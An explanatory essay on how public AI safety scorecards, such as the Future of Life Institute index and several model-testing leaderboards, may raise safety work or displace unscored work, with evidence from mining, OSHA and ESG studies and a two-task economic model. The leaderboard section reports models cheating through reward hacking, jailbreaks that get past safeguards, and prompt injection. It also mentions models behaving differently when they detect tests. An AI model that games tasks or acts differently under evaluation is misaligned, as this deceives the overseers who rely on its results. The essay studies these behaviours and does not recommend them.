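# How safety scorecards change what AI developers prioritise

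## What safety scorecards for AI developers measure

A safety scorecard is a published rating of several AI developers, or their models, by the same criteria. The developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train large general-purpose models. Nonprofits, university groups and testing firms publish the ratings. The criteria range from a developer's policy on whistleblowers to the share of harmful requests its model refuses.

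Every developer has limited safety staff and computing power, and a public grade rewards only some uses of them. A team with one free month before a release could prepare the new model for testers from outside the company, or it could harden the servers that hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy and run. One prominent scorecard gives credit for the outside testing, but its publisher admits that it cannot assess the server work. The grade might lead the company to do more safety work in total, move the team away from server security, or mostly change what the company writes down and publishes.

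Three terms help distinguish these outcomes. An *indicator* is one item on a scorecard, such as whether outsiders test a model before release. *Scored work* is safety work that can raise a developer's rating, such as giving those outsiders access. *Unscored work* is safety work that no indicator captures, such as the hours spent on the servers. Which work is scored changes whenever a publisher revises its indicators.

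*Displacement* is a fall in unscored work caused by the reward for scored work. For example, a company might move two engineers from its servers to supporting outside testers because the testing counts towards its grade. Shrinking the server team in the same year to save money would not be displacement, because the grade did not cause it. *Gaming* means raising a score without improving what the score should measure, as when a developer trains its model to recognise the questions in a refusal test and refuse those. Displacement can happen without gaming, since the outside testing may be genuine. Either one can make a score less informative. The general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards depend on it is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For instance, a refusal rate is less useful to a buyer assessing a model after developers have started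 to train for the test.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The scorecard in the server example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI has published four editions since November 2024, and the July 2026 edition was still the newest in early December.

Its staff first chose companies based on a public leaderboard of model capability from April 2026 and on who was still investing in frontier models, making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. They selected nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. They then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five came from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover serious incidents and military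 use.

| Domain | Indicators | An example | Best grade of any company | Share of the overall score per indicator, if weighed equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside experts test the model before release | C+ | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on Stanford's HELM Safety test | B- | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds trigger set responses | B- | 4.2% |
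| Existential Safety | 4 | Controls on the company's internal use of its models | D+ | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model | B+ | 1.7% |

The evidence was mostly public: research papers, policies, press reports, and the system cards that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. To fill gaps, the Institute sent each of the nine companies a survey of 35 questions, and five answered. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and passed what it had to seven outside reviewers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade per domain, against absolute standards, so in principle every company could earn an A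 or an F. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

The Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. A reviewer who thinks that elicitation (the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full abilities) matters more than bug bounties can grade accordingly. The last column of the table therefore shows only what the weights would be if every reviewer treated the indicators in a domain alike, which they don't have to do. A company that wanted to raise its grade with as little effort as possible would struggle to work out how much any single indicator counts. This probably makes it harder to game the grade by targeting a few indicators. The lack of fixed weights also makes the grade harder to interpret, and because the Institute keeps individual grades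 confidential, outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed.

Each domain supplies a sixth of the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it has. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so an Existential Safety indicator counts on average two and a half times as much. Half of the Information Sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice or answered the Institute's own survey. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. The work needed to satisfy an indicator varies at least as much as its weight. Signing a code takes much less work than running a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The Institute found that no company had run such a trial for the flagship models it assessed, so including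 an indicator does not guarantee that companies will do the work.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral was last with 0.33. The summary table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give OpenAI a C, although one sentence in the Institute's text mistakenly gives it a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. An extra 0.12 in any one domain, less than half a step on the letter scale, would have raised its grade to a C+. Small scoring changes can therefore alter a company's letter grade, but they are much less likely to close the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, which came fourth with 1.32.

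The Future of Life Institute's website also lists ways each company could score higher next time "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, fits that description, but some would take more, such as the first item on OpenAI's list, which is to remove its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Every developer can see fairly clearly from these lists what counts towards its score.

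### What the index cannot see

Companies control most of the evidence used to grade them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a developer does little safety work or just discloses little, that it cannot verify individual claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A developer that does good work without disclosing it may get the same grade as one that does nothing, and the quickest way for it to raise its grade is to publish that work.

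The security of model weights is an example. Spending on it is almost never public, so the Institute built no indicator around it and instead looked at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind's framework for its sound use of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. A company can therefore earn credit for its security plan even when outsiders can't see the security itself. This approach is sensible given the available evidence, but it means displacement could occur without anyone outside noticing.

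The Institute also acknowledges that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture. It is hard to tell from a policy whether engineers feel free to delay a launch, and the whistleblowing indicators cover only part of this. The Current Harms domain relies on standard tests and publicly reported incidents. The Institute wants readers to treat the test results as a minimum, because the tests mostly do not cover wrongful deaths, effects on education or the concentration of power. The reviewers' backgrounds also shape the grades, as any panel's would.

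### Narrower scorecards

Other publishers measure less and can measure it more exactly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates only disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the data and computing power used to build a model to the effects of its use. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. One group of indicators covers the five largest sources of each kind of training data, and a company that names its sources earns the credit whether or not it chose them well. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, both scored 14. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described this third edition as the current one and noted that a good model can have a poor transparency score.

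A developer can see from that index, almost line by line, what will raise its score, which is the opposite of the FLI arrangement. The researchers asked developers to submit their own transparency reports and assembled the information themselves for six that did not. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that effort drives much of the score. Some of the difference may be due to selection, as open companies are presumably more willing to submit reports.

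SaferAI, a nonprofit with a background in risk management, rates only safety frameworks. It assesses how a developer's published policy identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain of its own index, but its own panel decides the scores. The institute draws similarly on AILabWatch, Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker of safety research, which was last updated in September 2025. The scorecards are therefore not fully independent of one another. If SaferAI's indicators omit a practice, the institute's larger index is likely to omit it too.

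The remaining scorecards test models directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives no credit for policies or signatures. FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that gets past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The safeguards include the model's training to refuse and the filters around it. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest and the strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the models, though it stresses that this result applies only to the attacks it tried. It also held some attacks back, which should make the ranking harder to game.

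If a scorecard measured only refusals, a model that refused every request would come top. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on December 1, which avoids this problem by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to refusals. Four of the index's five tests are adapted from public ones. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests that use common tricks. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models (those that anyone can download) on its own machines without added safety filters, because that is how a motivated attacker would encounter each type.

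The index deliberately omits many harms. Artificial Analysis started with those that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children. It left bias, manipulation and privacy for later because the right answer there depends on judgement or context, and it also deferred deception and flattery of users. Industry partners helped to pick the harms of most concern, and the partners on the accompanying list of risks include firms that build models themselves, such as NVIDIA and AI21. Parts of the industry therefore had a say in what the index scores, though this may not have biased the choice.

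On the same day, the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tracks how models behave when they act as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. According to Gray Swan (2026), it has 17 tests, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. They cover chemical and biological risks, instructions that attackers hide in material a model reads (prompt injection), and reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. Although NVIDIA helped develop most of the tests, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that NVIDIA's own open model was the most vulnerable of all to prompt injection, failing 94.3% of the time.

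On Gray Swan's tracker, rates of reward hacking ran from 0.8% for an OpenAI model to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A second ranking shows that these rates depend heavily on the design of the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which also measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. It was the most honest model on CheatBench, and a Meta model came second at 39%, so any OpenAI model on the list cheated at least 39% of the time. On Gray Swan's tracker, according to iAfrica, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top seven places between them. The two lists may not cover the same OpenAI versions, so some of the difference could be real improvement, but Opus 5.5 is on both. A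 developer that trained hard against one of these tests might see little gain on the other, and a buyer who looked at only one could get the wrong idea of how honest a model is.

### Company or model, grade or report, voluntary or mandated

Arguments about scorecards go wrong when they apply a finding about one kind of rating to another. Ratings differ, for example, in whether they apply to a company or a model. A company can improve its own grade by adopting a policy, changing who can stop a launch, or publishing something it already does. To improve a model's score, it has to change the model or the filters around it, or game the test. Model scores also go out of date with each release and can vary a lot within one company. iAfrica reports that on Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection better than any other model, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the 62.8%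 rate of reward hacking, so a single score for Google would mean little. The FLI index mixes the two, since four of its nine Current Harms indicators test a company's flagship model.

A grade also differs from a report such as a system card, which contains test results and descriptions that readers have to interpret, usually without the same facts about a competitor. Grades provide both the interpretation and the comparison, so they are much easier to use in a headline or a purchasing decision. They, rather than reports, give a company a reason to care which tasks are on the list. Reports can feed into grades, as they do in the FLI index, but a company can publish many reports without being ranked.

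No law requires anyone to produce the scorecards above, but developers cannot opt out of being graded. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 and still received an F. A *mandated report*, by contrast, is a safety document that a law requires a developer to publish or send to an authority, with or without a grade. One example is the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of the largest developers. For its reviewers, the Institute matched its indicators to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice, some of which are in force and some still to take effect. It offered these as background and told the reviewers not to treat them as a marking scheme.

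None of these instruments is known to require an authority to grade AI developers against one another. Such a rule may exist elsewhere, but there is no established case to study, so the effect of a mandated rating on developers' work has to be inferred. Researchers can observe how developers respond to voluntary ratings, which have no legal force, and to mandated reports, which do not include a grade. Evidence on mandated ratings has to come from other industries, chiefly hospitals and schools, which have different reasons from AI companies for caring about a rating.

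## The case that published scores increase safety work

The people who publish safety scorecards mostly expect them to influence developers through other people. When the Future of Life Institute launched its index, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said he wanted to give the public "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand" (Hardin, *AI Safety Index Released*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the first review panel, called such ratings an essential step in holding companies to their safety commitments and thought they could encourage competitors to behave more responsibly. Wan and colleagues expect their transparency index to make developers more open, partly because they deal with the companies directly. They also hope to help policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors who are pushing for change.

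Zach Stein-Perlman originally wanted his scorecard, AI Lab Watch, to attract attention. By the time he launched it, he had concluded it was not on track to do so, and he mainly wanted feedback. He later rebuilt it and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he mostly saw it as "a collection of information".

The case that published scores increase safety work depends on whether a company's safety effort can grow. A developer that needs engineers to support outside testers can hire them or move them from product work instead of taking them from the server team. Large developers spend most of their money on building and selling models, so they have plenty to draw on besides the existing safety team. If a published score makes safety work more valuable to a company, the company can do more of the work that is scored without cutting the rest. A score could have this effect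 in several ways, each of which depends on different people caring about it.

### Companies that do not want to come last

Executives may dislike seeing their company below a rival in a public table. The institute encourages this comparison. It announced the July 2025 edition with the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), which gives someone at Google a reason to ask how to move back up. The comparison only has this effect if Google's leaders mind losing to OpenAI on safety and the gap reflects something they can change. If rankings changed for reasons unrelated to the companies' work, companies would soon learn to ignore them.

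In the 2025 transparency ranking by Wan and colleagues, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, landed in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a high one. This is a guess about motives based on five companies, which may have scored similarly because they have similar things to keep secret. If it is right, a ranking should do more to raise the worst performers than the best.

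Research on pollution gives some support to the idea that published scores increase safety work. KLD Research & Analytics rated American companies for investors seeking "socially responsible" investments. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied how the environmental ratings affected those companies. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

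Simply comparing rated and unrated companies could have been misleading, since an agency might choose to rate companies that were about to change anyway. The study therefore looked at what happened when KLD expanded its ratings, a decision the newly rated companies had not made. According to a summary of an earlier draft by the Dutch sustainability site Duurzaam Ondernemen, the study covered nearly 600 firms, and those that started with poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than the others.

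The expansion helps explain why a company got a rating, but it does not by itself explain why the poorly rated ones improved more. A company that happens to have a bad year will usually do better the next year, whatever anyone publishes about it. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a later study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that a favourable rating led companies to perform worse afterwards. Perhaps bad ratings shame companies and good ones let them relax, but some of both results could also come from companies drifting back towards the average.

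If good ratings do make companies relax, publishers should give them sparingly. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on an absolute scale, which helps because even Anthropic's C+ leaves plenty of room to improve.

### Customers and investors

Customers and investors can respond to a score by moving their money. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business readers that the index is more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. A score affects a developer this way only if buyers see it, care about what it measures, and have another supplier that is good enough. The last condition is hard to meet when one model is clearly best at the job. The three companies at the top of the 2025 transparency index all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the idea that corporate buyers ask for disclosure, though these companies may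 instead have less to lose by disclosing.

A much stronger test for investors comes from American mines. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law. The section required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to include their mines' serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. Most also had to file a notice within four business days of an "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards. The federal mine-safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site, and it was often hard to tell from it which parent company owned a mine.

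Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could therefore measure what happens when investors are more likely to notice facts that are already public. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, they compared the change in safety at mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with the change at other mines over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that made all mines safer, such as better equipment, would cancel out.

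The working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016) uses data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines, belonging to the 151 companies that had to report, with 23,533 other mines. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the reporting companies' mines relative to the rest. Injuries fell by 13%, in a comparison that left out very small mines and counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or kept them off work for at least a week.

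The disaster itself could have caused these improvements if public anger put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To check, the researchers looked at 2006, when deaths at the Sago mine attracted similar attention and led to a safety law covering every mine. Mines owned by listed and private companies responded alike that time. Their safety records had also followed similar trends before Dodd-Frank. Inspectors could also have become lenient and recorded serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to report. If so, minor citations should have held steady or risen, but they fell too.

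The fall in minor citations is also some evidence against displacement. Minor violations were not scored, so they should have increased if managers had neglected them to concentrate on serious ones. This finding may not carry over to AI developers, because the same habits probably prevent both kinds of violation in a mine, while server security and outside testing have much less in common.

Mines seem to have taken some of the extra effort from production. Coal mines' output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to the comparison group. Christensen and colleagues estimated that labour costs were about an eighth of revenue, so this fall cost the owners roughly 0.9% of revenue. (Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but that figure is the cost.) Supporters of AI scorecards hope for a similar trade-off, in which a developer releases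 its models a little later and spends the time on safety.

Investors reacted to the filings. Before the law, imminent danger orders appeared only on the agency's website, and the owner's share price did not measurably move. Once companies also had to file a notice, the price fell by an average of 0.7% within five trading days, although the estimate is statistically weak. Chicago Booth reports that mutual funds' holdings in the company fell more than twice as much after a filing as after a website notice alone. The reaction was strongest among funds committed to socially responsible investing.

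A scorecard could have the same effect on an AI developer that needs money from investors who treat a poor grade as bad news. Other investors might take a poor grade as a sign that the company is moving fast.

### Staff who can use the score

Safety staff compete with product teams for people, computing power and time before a launch. A public grade gives them an argument that does not depend on their own authority. For example, the Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model inside the company before its staff use it widely. Someone at OpenAI who already wanted this could point out that it would help the company's grade. This works only if managers care about the grade and the staff have enough influence to press the point. The indicators also have to match what the staff think is important, or the grade will strengthen somebody else's argument. Wan and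 colleagues say that some companies set up internal transparency processes for the 2024 edition of their index, so a rating can at least lead companies to do new work.

A study of workplace inspections clearly shows the importance of staff influence. In May 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States, adopted a policy of issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. Some regional offices already did this. In April 2009, for instance, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for hazards such as missing guardrails, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. David Michaels, who later headed the agency, called the approach "regulation by shaming".

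In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a dangerous workplace. A factory that receives a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one that receives $39,000, but it is much more likely to be in the news. This method, called regression discontinuity, looks for a jump in the results at the threshold. Johnson applied it to other nearby workplaces in the same sector, where managers and workers were likely to have seen the coverage.

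Johnson's 2017 draft describes about 150,000 inspections from 2009 to 2013. The main comparison uses only inspections with penalties within $10,000 of the threshold for a press release. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. A press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per later inspection at workplaces within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. Johnson tracked these workplaces for up to three years.

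OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers had little chance to aim for a penalty just below it, and Johnson found no sign that penalties bunched on either side. Publicity might change how often complaints and accidents happen, and these trigger many inspections, so he measured violations using inspections that nothing at the workplace itself had triggered, such as those OSHA had planned in advance. He also found that nearby workplaces had fewer inspections prompted by a death or other serious accident, which suggests that safety improved along with compliance.

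Johnson estimates in the published paper that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number probably depends a lot on how it is calculated. Both figures are large given how little a press release costs. Johnson's 2022 slides show effects on employers up to 50 kilometres away, and larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers.

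Employers improved only where unions were strong. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) says the most likely explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to make demands and unions helped them negotiate. If managers had reacted only because they feared a fine, employers should also have improved somewhat where unions were weak.

Safety staff at an AI developer would therefore need some power of their own, such as skills that are hard to replace or a credible threat to leave. They also differ from factory workers, who were demanding protection for themselves, because most of the people an AI safety team protects are outside the company. Publicity may also have less effect on the large AI developers, because they already know they will get a grade, whereas the employers Johnson studied were learning about a threat that OSHA had never announced.

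### Regulators and a list of good practice

A legislator can turn an indicator into a legal duty. Tegmark would clearly welcome this. In Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), another of the institute's announcements, he complains that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. A scorecard can help a legislator by showing that some companies already do what others call impractical. Wan and colleagues say the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models drew on the first edition of their index, as did a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. This is the publishers' own account of their influence, and a bill binds no company until it becomes law. Lawmakers also have to be willing to act, and officials have to be able to check whether a company meets the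 indicator.

The prospect of regulation may also make companies pay more attention to ratings. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that manufacturers KLD had not rated also reduced their toxic emissions as more of their peers received ratings, but only in highly regulated industries. These manufacturers may have expected to be rated themselves. If AI developers respond in the same way, a scorecard will do more where governments already supervise them closely, and will be a poor substitute for regulation elsewhere.

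Some companies may be willing to do more safety work but unsure what outsiders expect, and a scorecard gives them a list. In its index, the Future of Life Institute tells Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who can stop a launch. It tells Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework. A company could follow this advice even if nobody else read the index. The advice helps only if it is right and a lack of information is holding the company back. Lack of information could hold back a young company writing its first framework, but this is less plausible for xAI, which the institute advises to build a substantial safety team.

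Stein-Perlman was ambivalent about his grades, partly because a list of good practice does not need them. When a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why it had so many numbers if he did not feel great about them, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Another contributor, who had worked on the site's design, thought the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of text. On this view, the grades mainly serve to get people to read the list.

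### Scoring practices when the harms are rare

The main objection to this case is that mines, factories and polluters have results that people can count. Someone who doubts that publicity made mines safer can check the number of injuries. The disasters that worry many supporters of AI scorecards, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system, are rare or have not happened, so a clean record is weak evidence that a company is safe. Suppose a developer had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would still have a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, and its record would then look the same as that of a developer with almost no risk.

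Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, wants far lower odds than that. According to Cumming, he wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. No record of past accidents at a handful of companies could show this, so customers and investors cannot reward a developer for achieving it, and managers cannot learn from experience which precautions worked.

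A publisher can still score practices when it cannot score outcomes. Outsiders can often find out whether independent experts tested a model before its release, or whether anyone below the chief executive can stop a launch. The workplace studies give this approach some support, because the authorities in them also mostly publicised practices. Citations record broken rules, so OSHA could publicise the poultry plant's missing guardrails before anyone fell. Publicity about violations was followed by fewer injuries as well as fewer violations.

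This reply assumes that the practices on the list prevent the harm. Even in mining, Christensen and colleagues call the link between compliance and safety debatable, which is why they checked injuries separately. Nobody can yet make the same check for an AI catastrophe. Russell says in Hardin (2024) that much of what AI companies do under the heading of safety is "not yet very effective", and that the current way of building AI may never allow the guarantees he wants. If he is right, a scorecard could get companies to do much more of the work that is graded without making a catastrophe much less likely. Reviewers can give low grades to practices they think are inadequate, but they have to rely on their own judgement of what would work.

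The reply also assumes that a rater can tell good practice from bad. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel tested how well KLD's environmental ratings did this. KLD listed both "concerns" and "strengths" for each company. Companies with more concerns went on to have slightly more pollution and more violations, but the strengths did not accurately predict either. If AI scorecards are similar, a missing safety framework may be a better guide to a developer's practices than an impressive one. KLD's record is also a reason to be careful about applying the workplace studies to AI scorecards, because government inspectors had checked the guardrails in person, while the Future of Life Institute mostly relies on what companies publish or tell it.

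Tests of the models themselves depend less on companies' own accounts. A developer can see from FAR.AI's cost estimates, for instance, whether its work has made an attack more expensive. The cost of an attack is more closely tied to harm than a written policy is. But the estimates don't show how many attackers the extra cost would stop, and they cover misuse by people better than loss of control.

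## The case that scores draw effort away from unscored work

A scorecard made up entirely of good indicators could still leave a developer less safe if the scored work displaced unscored work that did more for safety. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard economic version of this worry. They studied agreements between a "principal", who wants several things done, and an "agent", who does them and whose results the principal can only partly measure.

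One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, and spend the time on the basic skills they covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay. Rewarding one task makes people work harder, but it also affects how they divide their attention between tasks. If attention is scarce, the second effect can outweigh the first.

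In some cases it is best to pay nothing for results. A homeowner who hires a builder can easily check whether the job finishes on time, but cannot easily write courtesy, attention to detail or good advice into a contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without some of that care, and the builder can switch freely between care and speed, a bonus for finishing on time does only harm, because the builder puts all his attention into speed. A fixed fee works better. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and the builder will divide this work however the homeowner asks.

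This argument assumes that AI developers had their own reasons for doing unscored work, because a score can only displace work they were already doing.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues report a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. A bonus for each item produced led workers to make more items at the expense of quality, as the theory predicted.

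### A model with two tasks

A small model shows what the argument depends on. A developer chooses an amount x of scored work and an amount y of unscored work. Each unit is worth something to the company for its own reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or thefts: b1 for scored work and b2 for unscored work. The scorecard adds a reward s to each unit of scored work. The developer chooses x and y to maximise

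(b1 + s)x + b2·y − ½(x² + y²) − g·x·y

The squared terms are costs that make each extra unit of a task more expensive than the last. The final term links the two tasks through g, which lies between −1 and 1. If g is positive, doing more of one task makes the other more expensive, as when both need the same engineers. If g is negative, doing more of one makes the other cheaper, as when both use the same tools.

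The company keeps adding each kind of work until the next unit would cost as much as it is worth:

b1 + s = x + g·y

b2 = y + g·x

Solving the two equations together gives

x = (b1 + s − g·b2) / (1 − g²)

y = (b2 − g(b1 + s)) / (1 − g²)

These formulas hold as long as neither amount is negative. In the formula for y, the reward s appears only multiplied by −g, so the reward reduces unscored work if g is positive, increases it if g is negative, and has no effect if g is zero. The table gives the results when b1 and b2 are both 1.

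| How the tasks interact | Reward (s) | Scored work (x) | Unscored work (y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0.4 | 2.53 | 2.27 | 4.80 |

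Total safety work rises in all three cases. When the tasks compete, the company gains 0.53 units of scored work and loses 0.27 units of unscored work. This is a net loss for safety if a unit of unscored work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of scored work. People who expect a score to increase a company's total safety work and people who expect it to reduce unscored work can therefore both be right about the same company.

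More generally, the reward does harm if unscored work is worth more than 1/g times as much as scored work. If the tasks barely compete, with g at 0.1, unscored work would have to be more than ten times as valuable, but at 0.9 it would only have to be slightly more valuable. The same comparison appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward, which in this notation depends on the value of the scored task minus g times the value of the unscored one. If the result is negative, the principal should penalise the scored task, even though it is useful.

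Larger rewards displace more unscored work. With g at 0.5, a reward of 1 would make the company stop its unscored work completely. But if the company had cared half as much about unscored work (b2 = 0.5), it would have done none even without a scorecard, so the reward could only add to its safety work. Displacement is therefore mainly a concern at developers that already do a lot of valuable unscored work.

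If g is exactly 1, the formulas break down because the two tasks are different uses of the same hours. The builder is in this situation and puts all the effort into whichever task pays more. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents rather than to the companies that build them. They conclude that any agent optimised against an evaluation will put too little effort into qualities that the evaluation does not cover. They assume in their proof that the agent has a fixed budget, so spending more on one quality means spending less on another. A company can hire more people, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to developers.

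### Which safety tasks compete

For most pairs of safety tasks, it is a matter of judgement whether the two compete for effort (the sign of g). They are most likely to compete when they need the same few people at the same time. In the last weeks before a launch, for example, the engineers who know the new model well enough to prepare it for outside testers may also be the ones who could investigate strange behaviour found in the company's own tests.

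Training a model to refuse harmful requests probably competes with research on whether models behave differently when they detect a possible test. Both need computing power and researchers who can train large models, but a refusal rate is much easier to put on a scorecard than the findings of that research. Outside testing could also make the servers that hold a model harder to protect, since each group with deep access to the model is another route by which someone could steal it.

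With other tasks, work on one plausibly helps with another, as apparently happened with serious and minor violations in American mines. The Future of Life Institute scores companies' controls on the internal use of their models. A company that logs what its AI agents do would score better on that indicator, and its security staff could use the same log to spot a stolen account. The company can also use software built for outside testers to test models it never releases. A good whistleblowing policy, which the institute scores, could reveal a problem that the institute cannot score, such as managers pressing engineers to skip checks.

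A scored task and an unscored one may compete for staff time in the month before a launch, when the number of engineers is more or less fixed. Over a year they may help each other, because the company can hire more engineers and still has the secure testing system it built for outside testers. A scorecard with a deadline shortly before a major launch could therefore displace more unscored work than one with the same indicators and a later deadline.

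### Why displacement and gaming need different remedies

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom officials caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to the state's tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. This was gaming, because the scores would have gone up without the students learning the skills. A teacher who stops setting essays and spends more time teaching basic skills is instead displacing unscored work, and her students do get better at what the test measures.

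Keeping the test papers locked up would have stopped the teacher in Greenville, but it wouldn't bring back the essays. Adding an essay to the test might bring them back, but a dishonest teacher could leak that question too.

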